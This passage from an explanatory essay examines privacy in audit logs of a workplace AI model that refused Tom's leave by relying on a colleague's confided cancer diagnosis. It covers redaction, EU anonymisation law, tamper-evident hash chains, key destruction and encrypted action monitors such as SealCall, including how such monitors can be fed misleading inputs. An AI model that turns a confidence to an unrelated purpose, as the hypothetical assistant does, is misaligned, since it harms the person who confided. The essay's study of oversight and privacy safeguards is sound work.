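Even if the filter caught 99 per cent of mentions, and the firm sent an auditor 100 transcripts with 40 mentions each, about 33 of them would still contain something the filter should have removed. To be 95 per cent sure that a single transcript was clean, the firm would need a filter that missed only about one mention in 780. Having fewer mentions would also help. If training made the assistant more discreet in its traces, so that a transcript had ten mentions instead of 40, a filter that caught 95 per cent of them would leave the transcript clean 60 per cent of the time.

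In practice, though, a filter's misses are not independent. A filter that recognises "Priya" once will probably recognise it every time, but one that fails to link the nickname "Pri" to her may miss it throughout. Misses therefore cluster in certain transcripts. Suppose a filter catches 99.9 per cent of mentions in half the transcripts and 90.1 per cent in the other half. The average is still 95 per cent, but about 49 per cent of transcripts have no leaks, compared with 13 per cent if misses were independent. Nearly all of those are in the first half. In the second half, fewer than 2 per cent have no leaks, and the average transcript has four.

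Claude Opus's uneven scores as a judge suggest that real filters can be this erratic. The firm should therefore test a filter on its own assistant's transcripts and count both the mentions it catches and the transcripts it leaves completely clean.

A single missed name can also reveal who the replaced mentions refer to. If the software changes "Priya" to "Engineer B" but misses one mention in a sentence that makes the connection obvious, the reader can decode the other 39. Plain black boxes would limit this damage but make the transcript harder to follow.

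### Why a perfect filter still exposes Priya

Suppose the filter finds everything, and the firm sends Tom this version of the trace: "With [NAME] away, only [NAME] could run the site. She is in [HEALTH] until [DATE], so I can't count on her." Tom knows that the first name is his and that the second must be Priya's, because she is the only other qualified engineer. He learns from the label [HEALTH] that she is ill. Even if the firm removed the second sentence, he would still learn that the assistant had ruled her out.

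The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, help explain what went wrong. Data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person, or if nobody relevant can identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The risk need not be zero, but it must be insignificant. The draft sets three tests, and the filtered trace fails them all:

- **No isolation.** The data must not contain a combination of attributes that is unique to one person. "Qualified to run the site" and "not the applicant" together describe only Priya.
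- **No linkage.** Nobody should be able to link the data to another dataset about the same person, as McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* puts it in simpler terms. The site rota lists the qualified engineers by name.
- **No inference.** Nobody should be able to use the data to draw a conclusion about a particular person that could affect her and that does not follow from general knowledge. Tom can conclude that Priya is ill.

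An example in the draft closely resembles Priya's case. A company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that five of them, who make up one team, are paid €480,000 in total. Neither document gives anyone's salary, but a reader who has both can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. Tom identifies the other engineer by the same kind of subtraction, because only two engineers qualify and he is one of them.

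Data that fails a test may still not be personal, because the firm can go on to consider who can obtain the data and what else those people know. In the salary example, only readers with access to the internal report can work out the sixth engineer's pay. The EDPB also describes a research institute with a table of patients' diagnoses. A patient's friends might recognise the patient's entry if they knew it was there, but the institute can discount them because they are very unlikely to see the table. The firm cannot discount Tom in this way, because the log concerns his own request, he has a right to ask about it, and he knows who works at the site.

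The firm could not argue that Tom has no reason to pry, because the draft warns against relying on a lack of motivation. Under the draft, organisations should also not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, so the firm should not label Tom's copy with either word. These details may change, as the draft was open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

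### When a code hides someone from one reader and not another

An auditor in another city may not know who Engineer B is. The Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025) largely determines whether the coded log is still personal data when that auditor holds it.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, transferred the shares of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, to a buyer. The SRB later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of their comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which had valued the effects of the SRB's action. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The SRB had created the codes so that it could prove in an audit that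 it had considered every comment.

Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The EDPS upheld their complaints. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte because it could not tell who had written them.

The CJEU accepted part of this argument. Coded data remain personal for an organisation that can match the codes to people, but they may not be personal for a recipient that can neither undo the coding nor identify people in other ways, such as by comparing the data with other information. The court did not decide whether Deloitte was such a recipient, because the SRB lost on another point. An organisation that collects people's data must tell them at that time who may receive the data, and the SRB knew who the people were when it collected theirs.

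Tom fails the second condition, however good the code is. The auditor might meet both conditions if the firm sent only "Engineer B judged unavailable, colleague asked: no". But the auditor may want the site rota to check the minimum-cover rule, and comparing it with the log would reveal Priya's name and make the log personal data again.

If the auditor handles the log on the firm's behalf, the EDPB would judge the data from the firm's point of view, so the data would be personal for both. An auditor who independently decides why and how to use the data gets a separate assessment. A contractual promise not to identify anyone can support technical safeguards, but it carries less weight than a legal prohibition.

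Under the ruling, if the auditor forwards the coded file to someone who might be able to identify Priya, the data count as personal data for that transfer and for anything the new recipient does with them.

Under the judgment, the firm should also have told Priya on 12 October, before any log existed, that auditors might receive what she typed, whatever code it planned to use. The CJEU explained that one purpose of this duty is to let people decide whether to hand over their data. If she had known, Priya might have asked for her site visits to be moved without giving the reason.

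The court also held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. If Priya's manager told the assistant, "I doubt she'll be back by May," that remark would be personal data about both the manager and Priya. If a filter removed only Priya's name, staff might still recognise the manager from the wording.

The EU is also revising the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. This is a negotiating position, so the final text may differ.

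### Removing too much

The firm could make the log safer for Priya by removing much more of it, but an auditor may then be unable to tell a fair refusal from an unfair one. The table shows two possible traces for Tom's request, one in which the assistant asked Priya whether she could cover and one in which it never asked her.

| Redaction | The assistant asked | The assistant assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
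| None | Priya told me today that her cancer treatment rules out site work until May. Refuse. | Priya is in cancer treatment until May, so I can't count on her. Refuse. |
| Names, health and dates | [ENGINEER B] told me today that [HEALTH] rules out site work until [DATE]. Refuse. | [ENGINEER B] is in [HEALTH] until [DATE], so I can't count on her. Refuse. |
| Every sentence about health | [REMOVED] Refuse. | [REMOVED] Refuse. |

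The middle row omits the diagnosis but still lets the auditor see the difference between the two traces. In the bottom row, the traces are identical. That would hurt a good employer, which could no longer prove that it had checked, but not a careless one.

Some filters remove the whole text, not just the private details. *Safer Reasoning Traces* instructed its judges to replace the entire reply with a redaction notice when they found a leak. That is sensible for a chatbot answering a stranger, but it would remove exactly those traces in which somebody's secret influenced a decision.

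Rules can also remove harmless text. Ahrend and colleagues warn that cautious rules may block too much, and two of their own patterns could do this in a log. One matches the colons in computers' hardware addresses, and the other matches month names in dates of birth. Applied carelessly to Tom's request, the first would delete every timestamp and the second would delete the dates of his leave, but neither would remove the word "cancer".

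The firm also needs to keep some personal details for the audit. Sex was one of the 11 types in the study, and a filter that removed it everywhere would stop an auditor from checking whether the assistant refuses men more often than women when they want to care for a parent. The auditor needs to know Tom's sex but not Priya's, so the firm cannot apply one list of forbidden details to everyone in the log.

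Replacing names with codes raises a similar difficulty when an auditor compares many decisions. If Priya is Engineer B in every transcript, the auditor can see that the assistant has ruled out the same person nine times without asking her. If her code changes each time, the auditor can't see this pattern. But nine linked records reveal much more about her than one does, and the EDPB notes that the more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. The firm might use the same code throughout one audit and then change it.

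### Redacting before storage or before reading

The firm can redact the log when the software writes it or when somebody asks to read it. Redacting it when it is written protects Priya better, because administrators, hackers and courts cannot get the diagnosis from the log if it was never there. The firm would still have to deal with the copies in the chat history and the memory store.

The drawback is that the filter's mistakes are permanent. If it deletes "Priya told me today", the firm cannot later show that the assistant asked her. The software must also choose what to remove before anyone knows who will read the log. A version with enough removed for Tom to read may be useless to an auditor, who may need details that Tom shouldn't see.

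If the firm instead redacts a record only when someone reads it, it stores the original and makes a separate copy for each reader. The auditor's copy can show that the assistant used a colleague's health information, while Tom's leaves this out. The firm can correct a bad copy or use a better filter later. But every administrator with access can still read the original, and a court can demand it. Under the draft guidelines, a copy may be anonymous for its recipient while the firm still has to treat its own data as personal and meet all its duties under the GDPR.

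Weak security for the original records can make people identifiable even from a coded copy. The EDPB gives the example of a media company that shares coded information with a public authority and keeps the original on poorly protected servers. The authority would obey the law and not break into the servers, but criminals might intercept the copy and break in to get the original, so the copy would not be anonymous for them. Encrypting the original would help to limit access, but according to the draft, encryption is not a form of anonymisation because it is designed to be reversible.

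Separate copies create another risk, because readers can compare them. Tom's copy might show that a colleague was unavailable but omit the reason, while a copy for a staff meeting might show that the assistant had misused someone's health data but omit the decision. Each looks harmless alone, like the two salary reports, but by combining them Tom would learn that Priya is ill. The firm should keep a list of every released version and check each new one against the earlier ones.

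The two methods work best together. The software can leave out the diagnosis when it writes the log, because an auditor can usually judge the refusal without knowing which illness Priya has. It can also replace names with codes at that point, with the key stored elsewhere. The firm could keep the unredacted trace for a few days under tight restrictions, so that someone can check what the filter removed, and then delete it. A court order might prevent the deletion, as OpenAI found with its users' chats, but a few days of traces would expose far fewer people than a year's. Redaction at reading would then only have to adapt the stored log for particular readers, such as Tom.

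An auditor who suspected that the assistant had misread the dates of Priya's treatment would have to say so before the original log was deleted. After that, the auditor would have only the redacted log and the firm's assurance that it had removed nothing except Priya's secret.

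## Logs that can be proved intact and still forget

The firm's assurance about what it removed is weak evidence, because a firm that wrongly refused Tom has a motive to delete the evidence. Engineers have a standard way to detect changes to a log, but it also flags a lawful deletion, such as the firm erasing Priya's diagnosis because the GDPR entitles her to erasure. A log can pass the auditor's check after such a deletion only if its designers planned for it.

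### A chain of fingerprints

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as the text's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint, so an auditor who has kept a document's fingerprint can check later whether the document has changed.

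In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what agents do, uses essentially this formula:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

H is the hash function, rᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Here are three entries from Tom's request, with made-up fingerprints of four characters:

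| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Memory result | Priya, 12 October: cancer treatment until May. Wants nobody told | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2. Reasoning trace | She is in cancer treatment until May, so I can't count on her. Refuse. | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3. Decision | Refused. Code: minimum cover | b204 | 59af |

If the firm changes "May" to "June" in entry 1, the text no longer produces the fingerprint 7c1e. The firm could replace 7c1e with the new fingerprint, but then entry 2 would no longer produce b204. It could also recalculate the whole chain in a moment so that everything matches again. The auditor would notice only if they had kept the old final fingerprint, 59af. In describing *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that approves or blocks agents' actions, Kodathala (2026) also warns that an entire log can be rewritten.

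Suppose the firm grants Priya's request by blanking entry 1. The auditor's software calculates a fingerprint from the blank, finds that it doesn't match 7c1e, and reports tampering. The auditor cannot tell whether the firm was obeying privacy law or hiding an entry that read "treatment finished in May". Entry 2 repeats the diagnosis, so the firm has to blank that too, which sets off the same alarm.

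### Guessing the text behind a fingerprint

Blanking the text would not protect Priya if the firm left 7c1e in place and told the auditor to ignore the mismatch. Anyone can guess a text, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with 7c1e, even though nobody can run a hash function backwards.

An administrator who has seen other memory entries knows their format. With 200 possible illnesses and 12 possible months, the administrator has 2,400 versions of Priya's entry to try. A computer that calculates a million fingerprints a second can check them all in less than a hundredth of a second, and a match reveals the diagnosis. Even if each version had 10,000 possible wordings, the search would take 24 seconds.

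The usual defence is a salt, a long random string that the software adds to the text before calculating the fingerprint. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion attempts a second, trying one guessed sentence with every possible salt would take about 10¹⁹ years.

A salted fingerprint is a simple form of commitment. The firm cannot later replace the original with another text, and a reader without the salt cannot check guesses about what it said.

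### Deleting the text and keeping the chain

With commitments, the firm can keep Priya's words out of the chain altogether:

1. When the assistant writes a passage, the software generates a random salt and a random encryption key for that passage alone.
2. It calculates the commitment cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ mᵢ), where sᵢ is the salt and mᵢ is the passage.
3. It puts the time, the type of event and the commitment in the chain, and calculates the entry's fingerprint from those.
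4. It encrypts the passage and the salt, stores them outside the chain, and keeps the key somewhere else again.
5. An auditor with permission to read the passage receives the key, decrypts the passage and salt, and checks that they give the commitment in the chain.
6. To erase the passage, the firm destroys the key and any other copy of the salt, deletes the encrypted text where it can, and adds an entry recording the erasure.

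After the firm erases Priya's two passages, Tom's record looks like this:

| Entry | What the chain contains | What anyone can still read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Memory result | 09:14:06, commitment a91f | The time and type of event |
| 2. Reasoning trace | 09:14:09, commitment 03dd | The time and type of event |
| 3. Decision | 09:14:11, refused, minimum cover | Everything |
| 4. Erasure | Passages 1 and 2 erased on request | Everything |

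The chain still verifies, because the firm has not changed any of the data used to compute its fingerprints. The auditor can see that the firm erased two passages and when the assistant wrote them, but not what they contained.

Kodathala's gateway does something similar. It clears old encrypted text but keeps the rows, and records the clearing in the chain. But Kodathala describes no salt for the message fingerprints that remain, so someone might still work out a short message by guessing. *Right to History* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the encrypted text instead of the original, which stops anyone without the key from doing this, but it does not yet implement the key destruction.

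Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also keep full text in a separate protected store and put only a pointer and a fingerprint in the chain. But they want each message kept for as long as the agent's memory holds anything that came from it. Under that rule, Priya's message of 12 October would be kept as long as the note the assistant made from it.

### Agent Flight Recorder

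The auditor needs a copy of the latest fingerprint that the firm cannot change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers store and extend together, so no single owner can quietly rewrite it.

Their recorder saves each action an agent takes as an event that includes what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a human approved, what ran and what changed. When an operator turns on the privacy option, the recorder encrypts this content and stores it apart from a short record of the content's fingerprint, the time and the tool's name. The short records form a hash chain.

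After every 100 events in the main set-up, the software combines the records' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. This is the Merkle root, and it lets an auditor check a single event with about seven other fingerprints instead of all 100. The software then joins it to the result for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t. The blockchain receives the 32-byte Rₜ and a link to the previous batch, but none of the agent's text.

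Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected from 100 transactions on a test network that publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

For a small office, delay matters more than cost. Tom's request produced six events, so a batch of 100 would take about 17 such requests to fill, and the firm could alter anything in the batch until then. Publishing once a day would be better, and at the cheaper network's price it would cost less than a dollar a year.

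The researchers tested the recorder by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry depended on it. Adding Merkle roots exposed every edit and deletion. Only publication exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log that share a beginning and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so an auditor who sees only one has no reason to doubt it.

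Once the firm publishes a batch, it no longer controls the history up to that point. It still controls the text, the keys and what reaches the recorder, and it can delay publishing.

The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that reasoning traces differ between models and raise privacy concerns, and that a vendor's contract may forbid customers to log them. Leaving out the reasoning would remove one copy of Priya's diagnosis, but the recorder would still save the memory tool's result as the outcome of an action. An auditor could still suspect that the assistant never asked Priya, since the log would show no message to her. That inference works only if the log is complete, which the recorder does not guarantee.

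The recorder is also better suited to detecting changes than to erasure. It calculates each event's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret, so if the firm destroyed only the key to Priya's event, it could calculate that key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key material. But by their formula, the firm could recalculate the batch key too, as long as it kept the master secret. Giving each passage its own random key would be simpler. The paper also doesn't describe a salt for the content's fingerprint, so an insider who knew the rest of an event might guess the missing part.

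### The European guidelines on blockchain

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (final version, July 2026) support most of the repaired design. They recommend keeping personal data off the blockchain wherever possible and storing only proof that the data existed, such as a commitment, on the chain. The material needed to open the commitment should stay elsewhere, under the organisation's control. They also advise that an unsalted fingerprint does not generally protect personal data well enough on a public blockchain.

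The guidelines treat even a salted fingerprint as personal data. Once the organisation deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the fingerprint to the original, provided the hash function remains secure and no copy of the salt has leaked. Elsewhere, though, the EDPB advises against putting hashed data on a blockchain at all, because it is so hard to erase. To follow both passages, a firm would publish only a batch fingerprint like Rₜ and keep the individual commitments on its own servers.

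The EDPB is more confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments. Every possible text fits the leftover value equally well, so even unlimited computing power could not recover Priya's diagnosis after the firm deleted the text and the opening material. The auditor gets a weaker guarantee in return, because no commitment can both perfectly hide a text and perfectly prevent its substitution. Someone with enough computing power could open a perfectly hiding commitment to a different text.

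The guidelines are much less favourable to public blockchains. Organisations should use one only if the purpose requires public access, and should otherwise prefer a blockchain limited to approved participants. They should also consider whether they need a blockchain at all, and they cannot excuse a failure to delete data by saying that deletion is technically impossible. Tom's firm would struggle to justify a public blockchain for leave requests.

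The firm probably does not need a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on storage nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. They think a public blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone neutral to trust. The firm and its auditor can agree on someone in advance, so the firm could send the auditor each day's final fingerprint. It could also use a timestamping service, as *Mandato* does. With an approved European service, the law would presume that the fingerprints were intact.

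Under either approach, regulators may not treat destroying a key as erasure. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. Encrypted text is still personal data, and someone may eventually break the encryption, so the firm should delete the encrypted text as well as the key whenever it can.

The readable parts of the chain may also still concern Priya. A stranger who sees a batch fingerprint on a blockchain learns nothing about her, but the firm knows who applied for leave and who else was qualified, so it can tell that an entry reading "colleague's memory read, 09:14:06" is about Priya even after the diagnosis has been erased. The label "Erased on request" also suggests to the firm that she had something to hide.

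The firm therefore needs a time limit for the chain itself. It could start a new chain every month and delete each old one when its retention period ends. The auditor would still have a copy of the last fingerprint, but it could no longer be linked to any record.

### Copies that survive

Destroying a key has the advantage of making every copy of the encrypted passage unreadable at once, including copies in backups. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that 32 data protection authorities surveyed or investigated 764 organisations. Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing data from backups, and some waited until a newer backup overwrote the old one.

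But keys have backups too, so if the firm's server fails and staff restore last month's key store, Priya's diagnosis becomes readable again. The firm should keep a list of destroyed keys and destroy them again after every restoration, much as the EDPB's report recommends for erasure requests in general. It should also keep key backups for a much shorter time than text backups.

Copies that the model has written are harder to erase. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations. A language model turned the conversations into summaries and facts for an agent's memory, and the researchers then erased the original messages. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with every file and all current keys could still recover 70 of the secrets, or some trace of them. Giving each item its own key reduced this only to 67, because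 the model's summaries had separate keys.

Their system, Linera, reduced it to zero. It calculates the key to each memory from the keys to everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. When the system destroys the key to a message, everything the model wrote with that message in its context becomes unreadable, and nobody has to find the copies. Text that left the system earlier stays readable, and so does the same secret in somebody else's message. If Priya's manager also told the assistant about her treatment, the manager's version would stay readable after the key to Priya's message was destroyed.

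Linera also erases many memories unrelated to the secret. If the system forgets a random share p of all messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)ᶠ. When p is 1 per cent, that probability is 37 per cent for a memory written from 100 messages and 96 per cent for one written from 4. In the main test, forgetting 1 per cent of messages erased 73 per cent of memories when the model summarised whole conversations, but only 3.8 per cent when it processed four messages at a time.

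Ameur and colleagues recover the lost memories by having the model rewrite them from the remaining messages. This can work for an assistant's memory but not for a log, because if the firm generated a new reasoning trace without Priya's message, it would not be the reasoning that led to Tom's refusal.

### Destroying keys to hide misconduct

A dishonest firm could use the same procedure to get rid of evidence. If the assistant had written that Tom's sister could look after their father, the firm could destroy the key to that passage and log "erased on request". The chain would still verify, and the firm would appear to respect privacy.

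The firm would find it harder to invent erasure requests if each erasure entry had to include a cryptographic commitment to the request it received. An auditor could then demand to see the request and ask the person who made it whether it was genuine. An outside party could also hold a second copy of every key and destroy it only after checking the request. The auditor should compare the erasure rates for approvals and refusals as well. If the firm had erased the reasoning behind 2 per cent of its approvals and 30 per cent of its refusals, confiders' requests would be unlikely to explain the difference.

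None of this reveals events that the firm never logged. *Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows why fingerprints cannot establish that. It cites a test with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. The agent's own software kept a log protected by a hash chain, but the chain flagged none of them because the record it protected was itself incomplete or false. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

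Priya, by contrast, cannot confirm that the firm destroyed the key. The EDPB's report on erasure tells organisations to verify that they have erased data and to be able to demonstrate it. They can show their procedures and the entry in the chain, but no calculation can prove that an administrator did not keep a copy of the key.

### One sentence that belongs to two people

The assistant wrote of Priya in its trace, "She is in cancer treatment until May, so I can't count on her." Priya wants that sentence erased, but it is also the reason Tom lost his leave. Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain* notes that information can relate to a person through its content or its purpose. The sentence is about Priya, but the assistant used it to make a decision about Tom, so he can argue that it is his personal data too.

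If the software gives the sentence one commitment and one key, the firm can only keep or lose the whole sentence. Linera would have the same effect. Erasing Priya's original message would make Tom's explanation unreadable, because the assistant had her information in its context when it wrote the trace.

The software can avoid this by splitting the sentence before it writes the log:

| Passage | Key | After Priya's request |
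| --- | --- | --- |
| The colleague is in cancer treatment until May | Key A | The firm destroys the key |
| The assistant assumed the colleague could not cover and did not ask | Key B | The firm keeps the key while Tom may need the reason |
| Refused, minimum cover | None | Remains readable |

The second passage still concerns Priya, but it contains what Tom needs to contest the refusal, and she has much less reason to object to it. The software has to make the split at the start, because nobody can divide a commitment afterwards. The split would also depend on the same imperfect filters as redaction. If a filter missed the word "chemo", the diagnosis would end up under key B.

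Splitting does not help when the dispute is about the diagnosis or its dates, because the auditor needs the original words. Before the firm destroys key A, an independent reader could compare the memory entry with the trace and add a finding to the chain, such as "the assistant read the dates correctly". That finding would be weaker evidence than the text, because nobody could check it later.

The balance is different for Leila's accusation that Tom planned to work for a competitor. Both its content and its purpose concern Tom, so the firm should not destroy it at her request while he can still challenge the refusal.

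### Pausing deletion during a complaint

If Tom complains before the firm has destroyed key A, the firm can put a hold on it. The GDPR lets the firm keep data that it needs for legal claims, and the EDPB's report suggests restricting the use of data while an organisation decides whether to grant an erasure request. With separate keys, the firm can do this for one passage at a time:

1. It moves the key out of the everyday system, so that administrators can no longer open the passage.
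2. It records the hold in the chain, with a reason and a review date but without the diagnosis.
3. It tells Priya that it has postponed the erasure and why, leaving out the details of Tom's complaint.
4. It destroys the key when the complaint and any appeal are over, unless another hold applies.

The hold should cover only the records needed for the complaint. Tom's case may require the memory entry and the trace, but not Priya's messages about her site visits. More than a dozen authorities in the EDPB's survey reported difficulties with the exceptions to erasure, and some organisations applied them without considering the individual case. A firm that froze every key after any complaint would make the same mistake.

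Priya may also ask first. Tom cannot request a hold on a passage he does not know exists, and the firm cannot keep her diagnosis indefinitely in case he complains. But the firm normally has up to a month to respond to her. It must not delay without good reason, but it could use some of that time to have someone review any decision that relied on the passage. In Tom's case, the reviewer would see that the assistant never asked Priya, record that in the chain and send his request back to a manager. The firm could then destroy key A, and the chain would still contain Tom's best argument.

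## Checking decisions without reading every conversation

A reviewer who sends Tom's request back to a manager may already have read about Priya's cancer. When oversight means people reading transcripts, each added reviewer is another person who sees what was told to the AI in confidence, and the people who confided in it seldom know who the reviewers are.

### Contractors who read chats

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that it misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The same month, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate ChatGPT's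 replies.

OpenAI's contractors read ChatGPT conversations to improve the answers, not to audit decisions. They look for faults such as flattery and condescending language, and they work separately from the teams that watch for threats of harm, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). But an auditor who read transcripts in bulk would expose people who confided in the AI in much the same way.

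The contractors do not see usernames, and a filter removes personal details first. However, OpenAI's own page about the filter warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where that person lives. According to Tech Times UK, users routinely ask the chatbot to keep secrets, as Priya did.

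OpenAI does not appear to have answered the class action publicly. On its help page for consumer services, OpenAI says it may send "select portions of content" to service providers bound by confidentiality, for annotation and safety work. In August, it argued in an earlier privacy lawsuit that the plaintiff had consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy, which tell users that third parties may receive their prompts (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)).

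Accepting terms may be poor evidence of what users expect. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, Tran, Lu and colleagues found that 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Users also cannot consent for the people they talk about.

### How SealCall scores an action it cannot read

In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to do without an outside reader. They considered a company that pays a specialist to check its agent's actions before they happen. In their example, an office agent may read internal price lists but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether an email breaks that rule, the specialist needs the instruction, the recipient, the text and its source, and the company may want to keep all of these private.

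Their system, SealCall, uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the result and get the answer that the original numbers would have given, or a very close approximation. SealCall works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email. A program called the controller, which the company runs and trusts, holds the action back and saves its exact details.
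2. The controller gathers the user's instruction, the proposed action and any earlier passages that mention the same names or values.
3. It turns this material into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, called a vector, so that similar situations should get similar vectors.
4. It encrypts the vector and sends it to the auditor, but keeps the key.
5. The auditor's server compares the encrypted vector with up to 32 encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns one encrypted similarity score for each.
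6. The controller decrypts the scores. If the highest reaches a set threshold, it blocks the action.
7. Otherwise it releases the saved action, after checking that nothing relevant has changed in the meantime. If no usable answer arrives, the action stays blocked.

The similarity score is a dot product, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. Suppose the proposed email has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and two unsafe examples have (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The scores are 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the controller blocks the email because its similarity to the first example is too high. The auditor's server does the multiplication without access to the email or the scores.

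### What the tests found

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed actions from two public collections of agent runs, 535 of them unsafe and 717 safe. Its average F1 score was 0.840. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked actions that really were unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe actions that the system blocked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1. SealCall wrongly blocked 11.2 per cent of the safe actions, or about 80. Together with its F1 score, this implies that it caught about 445 of the unsafe actions and missed about 90, so its precision was about 85 per cent and its recall about 83 per cent.

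Encryption changed none of the decisions in 760 comparisons. On an ordinary Intel processor, each encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds on average, or 0.663 seconds including preparation but not network transfer. The same scoring without encryption took about 19 millionths of a second. Encryption therefore made the scoring itself about 9,000 times slower, but someone waiting for an answer about three months' leave would not notice the delay.

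The quality of the judgement is a bigger problem. A standard statistical classifier, given the same input, reached an F1 of 0.913 and was also faster under encryption in the timing test. At a stricter setting, SealCall scored 0.812, while a simple classifier using the tool's name scored 0.846. Scores on these test cases therefore seem to depend more on recognising risky kinds of action than on understanding what the user had permitted.

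The researchers tested SealCall and other scorers on 80 constructed scenarios. They kept the proposed action and the history the same but changed who was allowed to receive something, for what purpose, on whose authority or after what earlier step. Each scenario had four versions, a safe and an unsafe case each worded in two ways. No scorer got all four right in any scenario. SealCall did worst when only the permitted purpose changed, with an F1 of 0.171.

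In Tom's case, the assistant's use of Priya's information was wrong because of its purpose. The firm could let the assistant read her memory entry to move her site visits, but not to refuse a colleague's leave. SealCall might stop an email to Tom that mentioned cancer, if the email resembled a known leak. It would probably allow "We cannot cover your post on those dates", because sending a refusal is normal for the assistant.

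SealCall also assumes the auditor is "semi-honest", meaning it follows the agreed procedure but may try to learn what it can from the data. A dishonest auditor could send back a false score, and the controller could not tell. Luo and colleagues suggest adding a proof that the server did the calculation correctly.

For an outside overseer, the more serious weakness is having to trust the company, which prepares the vector, holds the key and carries out the decision. A company that wanted to hide something could give the auditor a harmless vector or ignore the result. SealCall protects against a curious auditor when the client wants an honest check, so it doesn't give Tom the protection he needs from a company that may not want to be checked.

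### Checking an agent against its privacy policy

*AudAgent*, by Zheng, Chen and Hu, describes a tool of the same name that checks how an agent handles data. The tool runs on the user's device while the agent works. Several language models first read the agent's privacy policy and vote on what it means. The tool turns the result into entries with five parts: the type of data, how the agent may collect it, what the agent may use it for, who else may receive it and how long the agent may keep it. A local program then looks for sensitive data going into and out of the agent, and AudAgent compares each use with the policy.

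Using AudAgent, Zheng and colleagues found that many policies had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers. Many agents, including some that ran on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process these numbers through outside tools. AudAgent blocks such operations even when the policy would allow them.

A policy could protect Priya if it were specific enough. An entry might read "Health information from rescheduling requests may be used only to move the person's own appointments, shared with no one else, and kept only until the date given". AudAgent would then flag the use of her illness to decide Tom's request as a violation, if it recognised the data and the purpose. If the policy said only that the firm used information "to manage staffing", the same use would pass.

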